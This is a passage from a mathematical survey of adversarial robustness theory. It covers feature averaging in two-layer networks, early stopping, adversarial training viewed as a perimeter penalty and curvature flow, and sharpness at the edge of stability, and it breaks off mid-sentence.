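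Under these conditions, every KKT point of the margin problem classifies new examples correctly with high probability, even if the network has far more parameters than there are examples. If each class has a fixed share of the clusters, a single perturbation of order √(d/k) also flips the network's predictions on almost all new examples. A robust network with one neuron per cluster exists here too, and flipping its output takes a perturbation larger than √d/8. The bias that prevents harmful overfitting therefore also leads to a network that is less robust than this one by a factor of about √k.

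When the clusters are tight, with σ = 1/√d, a nearest-neighbour classifier labels new examples correctly and withstands perturbations of order √d, so the data do not cause this vulnerability. The perturbation that flips the network's prediction depends only on the cluster centres, so it works on every network the flow might reach. Frei and colleagues connect this to the observation that adversarial examples often transfer from one trained network to another.

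The assumptions are strong. For ten exactly orthogonal clusters, the condition on the centres and the noise requires about 3,400 dimensions if σ = 1/√d, and about 52 million if σ = 1. These conditions are sufficient, but the effect can appear in far fewer dimensions.

### Feature averaging

Frei and colleagues prove that the network is vulnerable but do not identify the function it computes. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, identify that function in a similar setting. They start gradient descent from small random weights and train only the first layer. After on the order of 1/η steps, the weights of every neuron that contributes to the positive class are close to a multiple of the sum of the positive cluster centres. The same holds for the negative neurons and the negative centres.

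The result can be pictured with each of the k clusters on its own axis, at distance √d from the origin. One group of neurons adds up the coordinates on the positive clusters' axes, and the other adds up those on the negative clusters' axes. A point from a positive cluster has coordinate √d on its own axis and about zero on the rest, so the positive sum is larger. Moving the point by √d/k backwards along every positive axis and forwards along every negative one makes the two sums equal, and any further movement in the same direction flips the output. Because these k moves are perpendicular, their combined length is only √(d/k). With 100 clusters, each move is 1% of the point's distance from the origin, and the combined move is 10%. In a network with one neuron per cluster and suitable negative biases, moves this small would leave the neurons for the other clusters inactive.

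The theorem requires the dimension to be at least of order k¹⁰, which is ten billion for ten clusters if the constant is 1. The averages still appeared within 100 steps in a simulation with ten clusters, 3,072 dimensions and 1,000 examples. Li and colleagues saw a similar pattern on CIFAR-10 after merging its ten classes into two groups of five, but they trained only the last two layers, on top of a network already trained on CIFAR-10. This test therefore does not show that averaging occurs throughout a deep network.

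Adversarial training at a radius well above √(d/k) would rule out the averaged network, which misclassifies the attacked points and so has a large robust loss. These theorems do not establish whether gradient flow on the robust loss would reach the network with one neuron per cluster.

More detailed labels can also prevent averaging, without adversarial training. When Li and colleagues trained a network to predict the cluster instead of the class, each neuron aligned with a single cluster centre, and the resulting two-class classifier withstood perturbations of order √d. The implicit bias of gradient descent favours this robust solution, but the labels alone do not guarantee it, since another network with almost zero loss on them fails at perturbations of order √(d/k).

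They also trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch to separate odd from even digits on MNIST, and two groups of five classes on CIFAR-10. Networks trained on the ten original labels were more accurate under l2 attacks than networks trained on two labels. This fits the theory, but the ten labels carry more information about each image, which might improve robustness for other reasons.

### A different activation function

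Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, keep the two labels and change the activation. Each neuron computes

max(0, w · x)^p / ‖w‖₂^(p−1),

which is an ordinary ReLU for p = 1. Larger values of p reduce the response to inputs at a wide angle to w. Their K cluster centres are orthogonal and have length 1.

They prove robustness for two hand-constructed classifiers. When the noise is small, the classifier that averages the clusters fails at an l2 radius just above 1/√K. A classifier with p ≥ 2 and one neuron per cluster withstands attacks of l2 radius up to almost √2/2, half the distance between two centres. With 100 clusters, the two radii are 0.10 and 0.71.

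In 2024, Min and Vidal conjectured that gradient flow from small initial weights leads to the averaging classifier for p = 1, and to the one with a neuron per cluster for p from 3 up to some limit. They proved part of this on a data set that contains only the exact centres, for the early stage of training, when the weights are still small and mainly change direction. During this stage, a positive neuron turns towards a weighted sum of the centres. In this sum, the coefficient of each positive centre that activates the neuron is proportional to the (p − 1)th power of the cosine of the angle between the centre and the neuron.

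For example, suppose a neuron's cosines with two positive centres are 0.8 and 0.6. For p = 1, the two centres have equal weight, so the neuron turns towards their average. For p = 2, the weights are 0.8 and 0.6, and the weighted sum points along the neuron, so the neuron does not turn. For p = 3, the weights are 0.64 and 0.36, which favour the nearer centre more strongly, so the neuron turns towards it.

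Li and colleagues later proved the conjecture for ReLU, with the second layer fixed. Min and Vidal proved in 2025 that gradient flow with the polynomial activation finds networks whose robustness does not shrink as the number of clusters grows, according to *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026).

Simulations with ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions agreed with both halves of the conjecture. In a test on odd and even MNIST digits, networks with larger p were more accurate under l-infinity attacks and slightly more accurate than ReLU networks on clean images. But the neurons did not learn individual digits, so the explanation for clustered data does not fully account for the improvement. These runs also used the Adam optimiser and larger initial weights, which the theory does not cover.

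### Slow convergence to the robust boundary

Even when the flow tends to the most robust solution, it can take extremely long to get there. Smorodinsky and colleagues study a network with one-dimensional input and two ReLU neurons,

f(x) = max(0, w₁x + b₁) − max(0, w₂x + b₂),

with the exponential loss and two training points, −1 with label −1 and 1 with label +1. The best decision boundary is at 0, a distance of 1 from each point. They prove that once both points are on the correct side, gradient flow converges to this boundary. Gradient descent with a fixed step size of at most 0.5 does so too, but for almost every starting point the margin falls short of 1 by an amount of order 1/ln t after t steps.

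Each neuron eventually responds to only one of the two training points. The boundary then lies at (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂). The numerator tends to a constant that depends on the initial weights, and the denominator grows only like ln t. If the constant is 1, a margin of 0.99 requires a denominator of 100, which takes about e¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴³ units of training time.

Gradient flow has the same slow rate as gradient descent, although Smorodinsky and colleagues present the slowness as a weakness of gradient descent that does not show up in the flow. In the final phase, the flow gives d(w₁ + b₁)/dt = exp(−(w₁ + b₁)), so w₁ + b₁ also grows like ln t. The slowness comes from the exponential loss, as it does for linear classifiers, rather than from finite steps.

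The flow can still have a useful margin early on. Suppose w₁ = 2.8, w₂ = −0.3 and both biases start at zero, so the boundary starts at 0. In the exact solution, the margin falls from 1 to about 0.80 at time 30, because the two neurons grow at different speeds. It then recovers to 0.85 at time 1,000 and 0.92 at time 1,000,000. Larger initial imbalances reduce the margin more. In 10,000 simulated runs from a standard random initialisation, 2,368 reached a low loss, and in about a tenth of those the constant in the numerator was at least 1.

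### Early stopping in linear regression

Longer training eventually improves the margin in the two-neuron example, but in regression it can reduce robustness. Scetbon and Dohmatob (2023), in *Robust Linear Regression*, study the gradient flow of the ordinary squared loss with unlimited Gaussian data. With input covariance S and true weights w*, the flow from zero weights is

w(t) = (I − exp(−tS))w*.

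Along a direction in which the inputs have variance s, the weights at time t are a fraction 1 − exp(−ts) of their true value. Stopping at time t = 1/λ gives fractions similar to those of the ridge solution, s/(s + λ), which minimises the robust loss for l2 attacks of intermediate size:

| t · s | Early stopping | Ridge with λ = 1/t |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.091 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

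Using this similarity, Scetbon and Dohmatob prove that for every ε, some stopping time gives a robust loss within a factor of 1.6862 of the minimum. If all the inputs have the same variance, the best stopping time gives exactly the minimum. In the earlier example with ε = 1, the robust minimiser is half of w*, and the flow reaches it at t = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Running the flow to convergence instead raises the robust loss by about 11%. The best stopping time depends on ε and on the unknown w*, so it needs tuning.

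The guarantee fails for attacks that can move some features much further than others. Suppose two uncorrelated inputs have variance 1 and true weights of 0.1 and 1, and an attack can move the first input by up to 10ε and the second by up to 0.1ε. Almost all the vulnerability comes from the first weight, which contributes little to the prediction. A robust model would set that weight to zero, but the flow increases both weights in proportion. At ε = 1, the best point on its path has about 25 times the robust loss of the model with weights (0, 1). More extreme examples make this ratio arbitrarily large.

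Scetbon and Dohmatob solve this by rescaling the inputs to suit the attack before training, which in effect gives each feature its own learning rate. For attacks bounded in a weighted l2 norm, this restores the factor of 1.6862. It also works for lp attacks, up to a constant factor, if the features are uncorrelated. As with linear classifiers, standard training can provide robustness if its geometry matches the attack, but this requires knowing the attack in advance.

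### Early stopping in very wide networks

Noisy targets and limited data give another reason to stop early. Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, analyse networks so wide that training barely changes their internal features. In this kernel regime, gradient flow behaves like linear regression on fixed features. They measure adversarial risk, the expected squared error after an l2 attack of radius ε on a new input.

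For n training examples and a target function with smoothness index s > d/2 (roughly, the number of derivatives it has), they stop the flow at a time of order n^((d+1)/(2s+d)). The adversarial risk is then at most of order

n^(−2s/(2s+d)) + ε^(2 min(1, s)).

No other method has a better rate over all target functions of this smoothness. The first term is the usual error from learning from n examples. The second comes from the attack and remains no matter how much data there is.

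If training continues long enough to fit the noise, the adversarial risk is instead at least of order ln(nεᵈ), provided nεᵈ goes to infinity. About nεᵈ training points lie within reach of the attack, and the model reproduces the noisy target at each of them. An adversary can therefore move the input to the one with the largest error. More data makes the attack stronger, since the largest of 100 standard Gaussian errors averages about 2.5 and the largest of 10,000 about 3.9.

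This can happen even when overfitting does no harm on clean inputs. Hou and colleagues consider a modified kernel with a narrow spike, which lets the model fit each noisy target within a tiny neighbourhood. The model's ordinary risk goes to zero as the data grow, but its adversarial risk diverges because the attack can move an input onto a spike.

The theorems leave a wide gap between the best stopping time and the time by which harm is certain. For d = 1, s = 1 and 100 examples, these times are about 22 and 10¹⁴, ignoring constants. Experiments by Hou and colleagues cover some of the range in between. They computed the exact kernel dynamics for a noisy sine curve in one dimension, a similar function in five dimensions, and the diabetes data that Ribeiro and colleagues also used. At radii of 0, 0.02 and 0.05, the risk first fell and then rose in all three cases. The rise was sharp for the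 sine curve but levelled off for the other two datasets. Because the same pattern appears at radius 0, part of the rise is ordinary overfitting.

A network with 100,000 hidden neurons, trained by gradient descent on ten one-dimensional points, showed the same U-shape, and its final function had sharp peaks at the noisy training points. Hou and colleagues also tried to repair overfitted models by taking their predictions on randomly perturbed copies of each input, discarding the extreme values and averaging the rest. This kept the risk stable in one dimension but worked poorly on the five-dimensional and diabetes data.

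## Does adversarial training smooth the decision boundary?

When a classifier can assign any region of input space to a class, adversarial training is equivalent to ordinary training plus a penalty on the size of the decision boundary. For small epsilon, this penalty flattens curves in the boundary and pushes it towards places with little data. The proofs apply to ideal classifiers, not trained networks.

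### A penalty on the data near the boundary

Suppose a classifier predicts label 1 in a region A and label 0 everywhere else. The 0-1 loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction, and the risk is its average. The input gradient of this loss is zero away from the decision boundary, so the first-order penalty on that gradient doesn't help explain how adversarial training affects the boundary.

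An attack of radius ε succeeds on a point if the classifier already gets it wrong, or if the classifier gets it right but the boundary is less than ε away. The first group of points makes up the ordinary risk. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2022), in *The geometry of adversarial training in binary classification*, write the second as ε times a nonlocal perimeter:

robust risk(A) = ordinary risk(A) + ε · Per_ε(A),

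where ε · Per_ε(A) is the share of the data that the classifier gets right but that lies within ε of the other side. The identity is exact for every ε. It holds for any way of measuring distance, and for a finite data set as well as a continuous distribution.

For example, let A be a disc of radius r in the plane. Near its edge, let the data with label 0 have constant density p₀ and the data with label 1 have constant density p₁, where each density includes the label's overall share. The attack succeeds on label-0 points in a ring of width ε outside the disc, which has area π(2rε + ε²), and on label-1 points in a ring inside it, which has area π(2rε − ε²). Therefore

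Per_ε(A) = 2πr(p₀ + p₁) + πε(p₀ − p₁).

The first term is the circumference times the total density of the data. The second vanishes as ε goes to zero.

The nonlocal perimeter measures a strip around the boundary rather than the boundary's length, so very fine detail hardly changes it. Anastasi, Cagnetti and Morini note in *Anisotropic Minkowski flows* (2026) that irregularities much smaller than the radius may add little or nothing to an unweighted perimeter of this kind. For example, if both labels have the same constant density, replacing a straight boundary with a sawtooth whose teeth are ε/100 high and rise at 60 degrees doubles the boundary's length but widens the strip by at most 0.5%.

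Bungert and colleagues prove that for Euclidean attacks of any radius, at least one minimiser of the robust risk has a smooth boundary, meaning that the boundary's direction changes continuously. This holds even if the best classifier without an attack has a rough boundary. Other minimisers can be much rougher, especially with finite data. If the only inputs are −1 and 1, with labels 0 and 1, and the attack radius ε is 0.5, predictions between −0.5 and 0.5 don't affect the robust risk, so a minimiser can switch between the two labels there any number of times.

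### The limit of a small radius

As ε goes to zero, the nonlocal perimeter becomes an ordinary perimeter weighted by the density of the data. For continuous densities, the limit is the integral of p = p₀ + p₁ along the boundary. Bungert and Stinson prove the convergence for bounded domains on which p stays above a positive constant. The densities may jump, but their total variation must be finite. They prove Gamma-convergence, which is designed so that minimisers converge as well as values.

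Without an attack, the best classifier is a Bayes classifier, which predicts the more likely label at every point. Where the labels are equally likely, either prediction is optimal, so there can be many Bayes classifiers. For small ε, the ordinary risk dominates the robust risk, and the perimeter breaks ties between Bayes classifiers. Under a further condition, Bungert and Stinson prove that, as ε tends to zero, any sequence of robust minimisers has a subsequence that converges to a Bayes classifier of least weighted perimeter.

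In one dimension, the weighted perimeter of a threshold is the density of the data at the threshold. If the two labels are equally likely everywhere between −1 and 1, and the density falls symmetrically to a minimum at 0, adversarial training places the threshold at 0.

The further condition limits how far a region must move to attain its limiting perimeter. Some regions must approach the least-perimeter Bayes classifier, differ from it by a volume much smaller than ε, and have nonlocal perimeters that tend to its limiting perimeter. A sufficiently smooth boundary and continuous densities are enough. One of Bungert and Stinson's own examples shows what can happen when the densities jump:

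| Interval | Density of label 0 | Density of label 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 to −1 | 3/16 | 0 |
| −1 to 1 | 2/16 | 2/16 |
| 1 to 2 | 0 | 5/16 |

The classifier predicts label 1 to the right of a threshold. Every threshold from −1 to 1 has an ordinary risk of 1/4. The limiting perimeter is 3/16 at −1 and 4/16 at the others, so the least-perimeter rule selects −1. But direct calculation shows that every threshold from −1 + ε to 1 − ε has the same robust risk, 1/4 + ε/4, and that no classifier has a lower one. Adversarial training therefore does not favour −1. Attaining the smaller perimeter would require moving the threshold left to −1 − ε, and the extra errors would add more risk than the smaller perimeter removes.

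When the Bayes classifier is unique, the remaining question is how far the attack moves its boundary. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, assume that the gap between p₀ and p₁ grows at least in proportion to the distance from the Bayes boundary. They prove that, within any bounded region, the robust classifier stays within a distance of order ε of the Bayes classifier if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and of order √ε if it has corners. The result covers attacks in any norm, with smoothness defined to suit the norm. *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2024) gives a weaker bound of order ε^(1/(d+2)) in d dimensions. For ε = 0.01 and d = 10, ignoring constants, the older bound is 0.68, while the newer ones are 0.01 for a smooth boundary and 0.1 for one with corners.

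A rough calculation explains the square root. Rounding a corner to a radius s leaves a curvature of about 1/s, so the perimeter penalty pushes on the boundary with a strength of about ε/s. The gap between the two densities opposes this push and is proportional to s at a distance s from the Bayes boundary. The two balance when s is about √ε, so adversarial training can round a sharp corner over a distance much larger than ε.

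### Epsilon as time

García Trillos and Murray (2020), in *Adversarial classification*, treat ε as time and derive how the optimal boundary moves as the adversary grows stronger. In one dimension, suppose that the region with predicted label 1 ends on the right at b. Moving b slightly to the right exposes label-0 points at b + ε to the attack and protects label-1 points at b − ε. At the optimum these effects cancel:

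p₁(b − ε) = p₀(b + ε).

Differentiating with respect to ε gives a differential equation for b. At ε = 0 it is

db/dε = −p′(b) / (p₀′(b) − p₁′(b)).

The denominator is positive because label 0 becomes the more likely label to the right of b. The boundary therefore starts to move towards lower total density.

In their example, the two labels are equally common and the inputs for each are normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for label 1, and mean 2 and standard deviation 2 for label 0. The Bayes classifier predicts label 1 between −2.57 and 1.24. For ε = 0.1, the balance equations give a wider interval, from −2.83 to 1.31, so both boundaries move to where there is less data.

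The balance equation is only a necessary condition for an optimum. García Trillos and Murray prove that, in one dimension, its solution is the global optimum for all ε up to some positive value. They assume that the densities are smooth and cross at finitely many points, with different slopes at each. The proof pairs points with opposite labels that are at most 2ε apart. The attack can move both points of a pair to their midpoint, where the classifier must get one of them wrong. The total mass of such pairs is therefore a lower bound on the robust risk of every classifier, and the solution attains this bound.

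In higher dimensions, curvature also matters. Let n be the outward normal at a boundary point x, and let κᵢ be the principal curvatures, each of which is 1/r for a sphere of radius r. The surface at distance ε outside a convex region has a larger area than the boundary, and the surface at distance ε inside it has a smaller area. The balance becomes

p₁(x − εn) · Π(1 − εκᵢ) = p₀(x + εn) · Π(1 + εκᵢ),

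where Π is the product over the principal curvatures. With κ for their sum, differentiating at ε = 0 gives the outward speed of the boundary:

V = −(∂p/∂n + pκ) / (∂p₀/∂n − ∂p₁/∂n).

García Trillos and Murray print the denominator with the opposite sign in their general formula, but their one-dimensional equation and worked example agree with the sign here.

The first term in the numerator moves the boundary towards sparser data, and the second moves it inwards wherever it bulges outwards. The denominator measures how sharply the labels separate, so the boundary moves faster where they separate gradually. Minimising the ordinary risk plus ε times the weighted perimeter gives the same initial speed.

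Their worked example isolates the curvature term. The inputs are uniform on the unit ball, and the probability of label 0 equals the distance from the centre, so the Bayes classifier predicts label 1 inside a ball of radius 1/2. In the plane, the balance equation can be solved exactly:

r(ε) = (1 + √(1 − 8ε − 16ε²))/4.

The radius falls from 0.5 to 0.437 at ε = 0.05. Above ε ≈ 0.104 the equation has no solution. From about ε = 0.089, predicting label 0 everywhere already has a lower robust risk than any disc. The differential equation does not reflect this change, which is one reason the global results are limited to small ε. In higher dimensions, the corresponding theorem also assumes that the flow has a smooth solution, but García Trillos and Murray do not prove that one exists.

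The density term can make the boundary longer. If the total density in the plane is a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and the boundary is a circle of radius r centred on the Gaussian's mean, the numerator is p(1/r − r). For r > 1 this is negative, so the circle grows. Its weighted perimeter falls because the density drops faster than the circumference rises. The claim that adversarial training shortens the boundary is therefore only approximately right.

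### Mean curvature flow

With constant density and no labels, the curvature term alone gives mean curvature flow, in which every boundary point moves inwards at a speed equal to κ. For a disc in the plane this means dr/dt = −1/r, so a disc of radius 1 has radius √(1 − 2t) at time t and vanishes at t = 0.5. Small bumps have high curvature, so they flatten quickly.

Ordinary adversarial training does not produce such a flow by repetition. Fitting the same labels again with the same ε leads back to the same minimisation problem. Bungert, Laux and Stinson obtain a flow by changing the objective. Dividing the ordinary robust risk by ε gives

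average over x of [ (1/ε) · 1{A is wrong at x} ] + Per_ε(A),

where 1{·} is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. In their scheme, the region Aₖ from the previous round replaces the labels in the first term, and the next region minimises

average over x of [ (dist(x, ∂Aₖ)/ε) · 1{A and Aₖ disagree at x} ] + Per_ε(A),

where dist(x, ∂Aₖ) is the distance from x to the previous boundary. There are two differences from adversarial training. The error term compares the new classifier with the previous one instead of with the true labels, and a disagreement costs more the further it lies from the previous boundary. The true labels still affect the nonlocal perimeter.

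Without the distance factor, the boundary would get stuck. Suppose both labels have density 1/2 everywhere, so that the nonlocal perimeter of a disc of radius r is exactly 2πr. Shrinking the radius by a small amount s would add about 2πrs/ε to the disagreement term and take only 2πs off the perimeter, so a disc with r > ε would not shrink. With the distance factor, the disagreement term grows by only about πrs²/ε, which is less than the reduction in perimeter when s is small. The best new radius r′ satisfies r − r′ = ε/r′, which is an implicit Euler step of size ε for dr/dt = −1/r. Starting from radius 1, eighteen steps with ε = 0.01 give a radius of 0.799, compared with the exact value of 0.8.

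Bungert, Laux and Stinson prove that, as ε goes to zero, the scheme approximates a weighted mean curvature flow. The proof relies on the scheme being monotone, so a region that starts inside another stays inside it, and consistent, so a single step moves a smooth boundary by the right amount to leading order. In their flow, the outward speed is −(κ + (1/p) · ∂p/∂n). This has the same two terms as the equation of García Trillos and Murray, but without the denominator that measured how sharply the labels separate.

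The difference matters over long times. With uniform density, the modified flow eventually shrinks every bounded region to nothing, even one that the labels clearly support. Adversarial training keeps comparing the classifier with the labels, so at small ε its boundary stays near the Bayes boundary. Bungert, Laux and Stinson suggest that adversarial training may work because it locally minimises the length of the boundary. Their theorem makes this plausible, but it applies to the modified scheme rather than to adversarial training itself.

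Anastasi and colleagues take the limits separately, first constructing the continuous flow of an unweighted nonlocal perimeter at a fixed radius and then letting the radius go to zero. Under some technical conditions, the result is a curvature flow adapted to the norm, including norms such as l-infinity whose balls have flat faces. Their flow doesn't include labels or a data density.

The numerical illustrations are all low-dimensional. Besides the one-dimensional example with two normal distributions, García Trillos and Murray simulated their approximate flow in the plane, with two Gaussian clusters per label and an S-shaped Bayes boundary. The decision boundary moved almost as it would under plain mean curvature flow, because the total density varied little near it. García Trillos and Murray describe the simulation as an illustration rather than a detailed study, and they did not compare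 it with an adversarially trained classifier.

### What is missing for networks

A network's parameters limit how its boundary can move. A linear classifier's boundary is flat, so it cannot bend to avoid dense data. Morris and colleagues cite earlier work in which no linear classifier is both accurate and robust, but they prove that a sufficiently flexible classifier loses little geometric accuracy. They also cite a recent proof that the preference for a small perimeter persists in parametric models. These results describe minimisers, and gradient descent on a network may not find one.

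Finite data are a more serious obstacle. Bungert and Stinson prove a version of their limit for N random data points, but in d ≥ 3 dimensions ε must shrink more slowly than (ln N/N)^(1/d). For 50,000 images with 3,072 values each, this quantity is 0.997, and any small ε is well below it. The result of Morris and colleagues requires at least about ε^(−Cd) data points, with C between 1.5 and 3. For ε = 0.1, d = 10 and C = 2, that is 10²⁰. Real images may lie close to a set of much lower dimension, which could reduce these numbers, but the theorems assume that the data fill the space.

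The small-radius expansion can also be inaccurate in high dimension. The derivation of V replaces the product Π(1 + εκᵢ) with 1 + εκ. For a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions and ε = 0.01, the product is 1.01³⁰⁷¹, or about 2 × 10¹³, while the approximation gives 32. The curvature flow would describe the motion of such a boundary only if ε were far below 1/3,000. A network's boundary may curve in far fewer directions, in which case the approximation would hold for larger ε.

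Training also usually minimises a different loss, cross-entropy, which depends on the confidence of each prediction as well as on the location of the boundary. Bungert and colleagues extend their identity to classifiers with outputs between 0 and 1, but they use the absolute difference between output and label as the loss. The penalty then adds up the nonlocal perimeters of the regions where the output exceeds each possible threshold.

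Direct measurements on trained networks suggest that adversarial training smooths the decision boundary. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) reports that it makes the boundary closer to linear, both between correctly classified test images and near adversarial examples. The boundary had a higher mean curvature near adversarial examples than between test images. Every boundary point had both positive and negative curvatures, which can cancel in the mean, so a boundary with low mean curvature is not necessarily flat. The curvature term predicts a flatter boundary, but a penalty on the network's sensitivity to its input could have the same effect.

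## How far does training with ordinary step sizes depart from the flow?

The robust loss never rises along its gradient flow, but practitioners often use steps large enough to make it rise and fall repeatedly. In linear classification under l-infinity attacks, any constant step size leads to the same limiting direction as the flow, though the loss can behave very differently during training. In neural networks, large steps also seem to affect adversarial training differently from standard training.

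### A loss that stays high

Large steps can speed up standard logistic regression on separable data. According to earlier results that Feng and Paudice cite, any fixed step size up to 1 reduces the loss to order 1/T after T steps, up to logarithmic factors. A constant step size proportional to T can reduce it to order 1/T², though the loss may oscillate at first before it decreases monotonically.

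Feng and Paudice prove that l-infinity adversarial training has no comparable guarantee. For any radius ε below 2 and any number of steps T above 64/ε, they construct a data set that a linear classifier can separate even under attack. Gradient descent from zero weights on this data still has a robust loss of at least ln(1 + ε/192) after T steps, whatever constant step size is used. If training continues indefinitely, the loss also rises infinitely often.

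The data set is a single example with label +1,

x = (2, 1/q, …, 1/q), where q = 4T² and there are q² small features.

Each small feature is below ε, so the classifier with the largest robust margin uses only the first feature. The small weights all start at zero and receive the same updates, so they share one value u. If v is the first weight, the score under attack is

M = (2 − ε)v + qu − εq²|u|.

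After the first step, each update adds ηp(2 − ε) to v and ηp(1/q − ε · sign(u)) to u, where p = 1/(1 + exp(M)).

Gradient flow would keep u at zero, because the allowed velocities at the kink of the l1 norm include zero. Gradient descent leaves the kink on its first step, because the usual convention sets the norm's derivative to zero there, and u rises to η/(2q). The second step lowers u by almost ηε, to well below zero, and the third raises it above zero again. Each weight may move only slightly, but q² weights move together.

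For ε = 1 and T = 100, there are 1.6 billion small features. With step size η = 1, the robust loss jumps from 0.69 to about 20,000 after one step and 1.6 billion after two. After 100 steps it is still about 1.6 billion, whereas the flow's loss at time 100 is 0.01.

Smaller steps shrink these jumps but also slow the growth of v. The proof treats small and large steps separately, and in this example the threshold between them is η ≈ 0.007. Below it, the score after 100 steps is at most 0.69, so the loss is at least 0.40. Above it, the small weights keep the loss above 17. Both are far above the general lower bound, which is 0.005 for ε = 1.

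The theorem is consistent with convergence because it uses a different data set for each T. Feng and Paudice prove that the robust loss falls like 1/t on any fixed data set that remains separable under attack, up to logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the data and the step size. In the example, u never grows much beyond ηε in size, while v grows without limit and eventually dominates the score. With η = 1, v takes at least 1.6 billion steps to outweigh the most that the small weights can subtract.

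Even then, the loss still rises occasionally. Late in training, p barely changes between steps. When u goes from positive to negative and back, it ends up higher by about 2ηp/q, which lowers the score by 2ηp(εq − 1). Over the same two steps, the growth of v raises the score by only 2ηp(2 − ε)². Since εq is large, the score falls overall and the loss rises, by amounts that shrink as p goes to zero.

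The robust margin is 2 − ε for every T, so the data do not become harder to separate as T grows. The dimension, 16T⁴ + 1, does grow, and the length of the attacked example grows with it and can reach about εq, although the original has length √5. If the dimension, the margin, the input lengths and the number of examples are all bounded, the standard analysis of subgradient descent gives a constant step size with which training reaches any chosen loss within a bounded number of steps. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that ignores the dimension, but it does not show that training usually stalls. The construction also relies on the kinks of the l1 norm, so it does not apply to l2 attacks.

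### The edge of stability

The sharpness threshold of 2/η follows from a short calculation. Let g be the gradient, H the matrix of second derivatives and S its largest eigenvalue, the sharpness. If the loss is quadratic near θ, one step gives

L(θ − ηg) = L(θ) − η‖g‖² + (η²/2) g · Hg ≤ L(θ) − η(1 − ηS/2)‖g‖².

The loss therefore falls whenever S is below 2/η. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) attributes this guarantee to classical optimisation theory.

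In full-batch standard training, the sharpness of a neural network typically rises to this threshold and hovers there, as it did for the vision transformer described earlier. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) found that the loss then oscillates but continues to fall over longer periods, and that gradient descent neither diverges nor jumps permanently to a flatter region. Reducing the step size makes the sharpness rise again to the new threshold. The step size therefore imposes a limit on sharpness that gradient flow does not have.

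*Edge Flow* (2026) proposes another differential equation that reproduces some of this behaviour, namely the loss spikes and oscillating sharpness of gradient descent. The threshold depends on the algorithm. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024) finds that, for training on random batches, stability depends on a sharpness computed from the batches, not from the full data set.

An inner maximisation can also move the threshold. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and the Edge of Stability* (2023) studies a method that perturbs the weights, rather than the inputs, by a distance ρ to raise the loss. The threshold becomes

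(‖g‖/2ρ) · (√(1 + 8ρ/(η‖g‖)) − 1).

For step size η = 0.01, perturbation radius ρ = 0.05 and gradient norm ‖g‖ = 1, the stability threshold on the Hessian norm is 54 for sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), compared with 200 for ordinary gradient descent. The SAM threshold falls to 19 when ‖g‖ = 0.1.

### Sharpness in adversarial training

Feng and Paudice measured sharpness during adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network, a residual network and a vision transformer, using full-batch gradient descent and squared loss. In standard training, sharpness rose and then oscillated around 2/η, except for the fully connected network at η = 0.005. In adversarial training, sharpness also rose, but then oscillated with a downward trend and ended far below 2/η. The robust loss began to oscillate at about the same time, but still fell over longer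 periods.

The pattern appeared under l-infinity and l2 attacks, with FGSM and with PGD, and on photographs of house numbers as well as CIFAR-10. The results may not extend to full-scale training, because the networks all had fewer than a million parameters, the CIFAR-10 runs used at most 1,000 images from four classes, and the l-infinity radii were 2/255 to 4/255, below the usual 8/255.

Adversarial training changes its inputs at every step, which could itself disturb the sharpness. To test this, Feng and Paudice trained the convolutional network with small random perturbations instead of attacks. The sharpness then behaved much as in standard training, so changing the inputs is not enough to produce the decline.

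The sharpness measurement holds the attacked inputs fixed, so it leaves out how the attack responds to the weights. For sign attacks, the perturbation changes only when an entry of the input gradient changes sign, so the measurement omits only the abrupt changes at those points. Under l2 attacks, the perturbation can also change direction gradually, which adds curvature that the measurement leaves out.

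The loss can rise even when sharpness of this kind is low. In the earlier regression with one data point and ε = 0.1, the curvature is 0.81 on one side of the kink and 1.21 on the other. With η = 0.1 the threshold is 20, yet a step from w = 0.999 crosses the kink and raises the robust loss from 0.0051 to 0.0059. Kinks might also explain why the networks' robust loss oscillated while their sharpness declined, but Feng and Paudice did not test this.

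### A model with two weights

To explain the decline, Feng and Paudice analyse a model with two weights, a and b, and the loss

max over |δ| ≤ ε of ℓ((a + δ)b).

Here ℓ is the Huber loss, which is quadratic between −1 and 1 and linear elsewhere. The starting weights are large, with b > a > 0 and b² − a² slightly above 2/η.

Without an attack, the loss is zero whenever a or b is zero. Training ends with a = 0 and b still large, where the sharpness, b², is slightly below 2/η for small η. With an attack, the worst perturbation changes the loss to ℓ((|a| + ε)b), which is zero only when b = 0. Training first brings a close to zero, and a then stays within order √η of zero. Because |a| + ε is at least ε, b continues to shrink. In the quadratic region, each step multiplies b by 1 − η(|a| + ε)².

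The final sharpness is (|a| + ε)², which is of order η + ε². Ignoring constants, this is about 0.02 for η = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, compared with 200 at the edge of stability. The proof requires η to be small enough for the given ε and assumes that training never lands exactly on a kink. The decline can be slow. At these settings, b may need about 10,000 steps to shrink by a factor of e.

In this model, the low sharpness comes mainly from the attack rather than the large steps. Under gradient flow on the same robust loss, a reaches zero and stays there while b shrinks to zero, so the final sharpness is ε². Gradient descent adds only a term of order η. But in standard training, the flow ends with a sharpness slightly above 2/η, and finite steps bring it below that threshold. It is unclear whether this explanation applies to the networks, because Feng and Paudice did not compare them with a gradient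 flow on the robust loss.

### Finite steps with two players

Adversarial training resembles a game in which one player adjusts the weights and the other adjusts the perturbation. Backward error analysis, the technique behind the modified loss for one player, also extends to games. Rosca, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Discretization Drift in Two-Player Games*, derived the corrections for two players who update by gradient steps. Suppose that players θ and φ minimise the losses E and F, and that both update at the same time with step size η. To match one step up to an error of order η³, the flow for θ becomes

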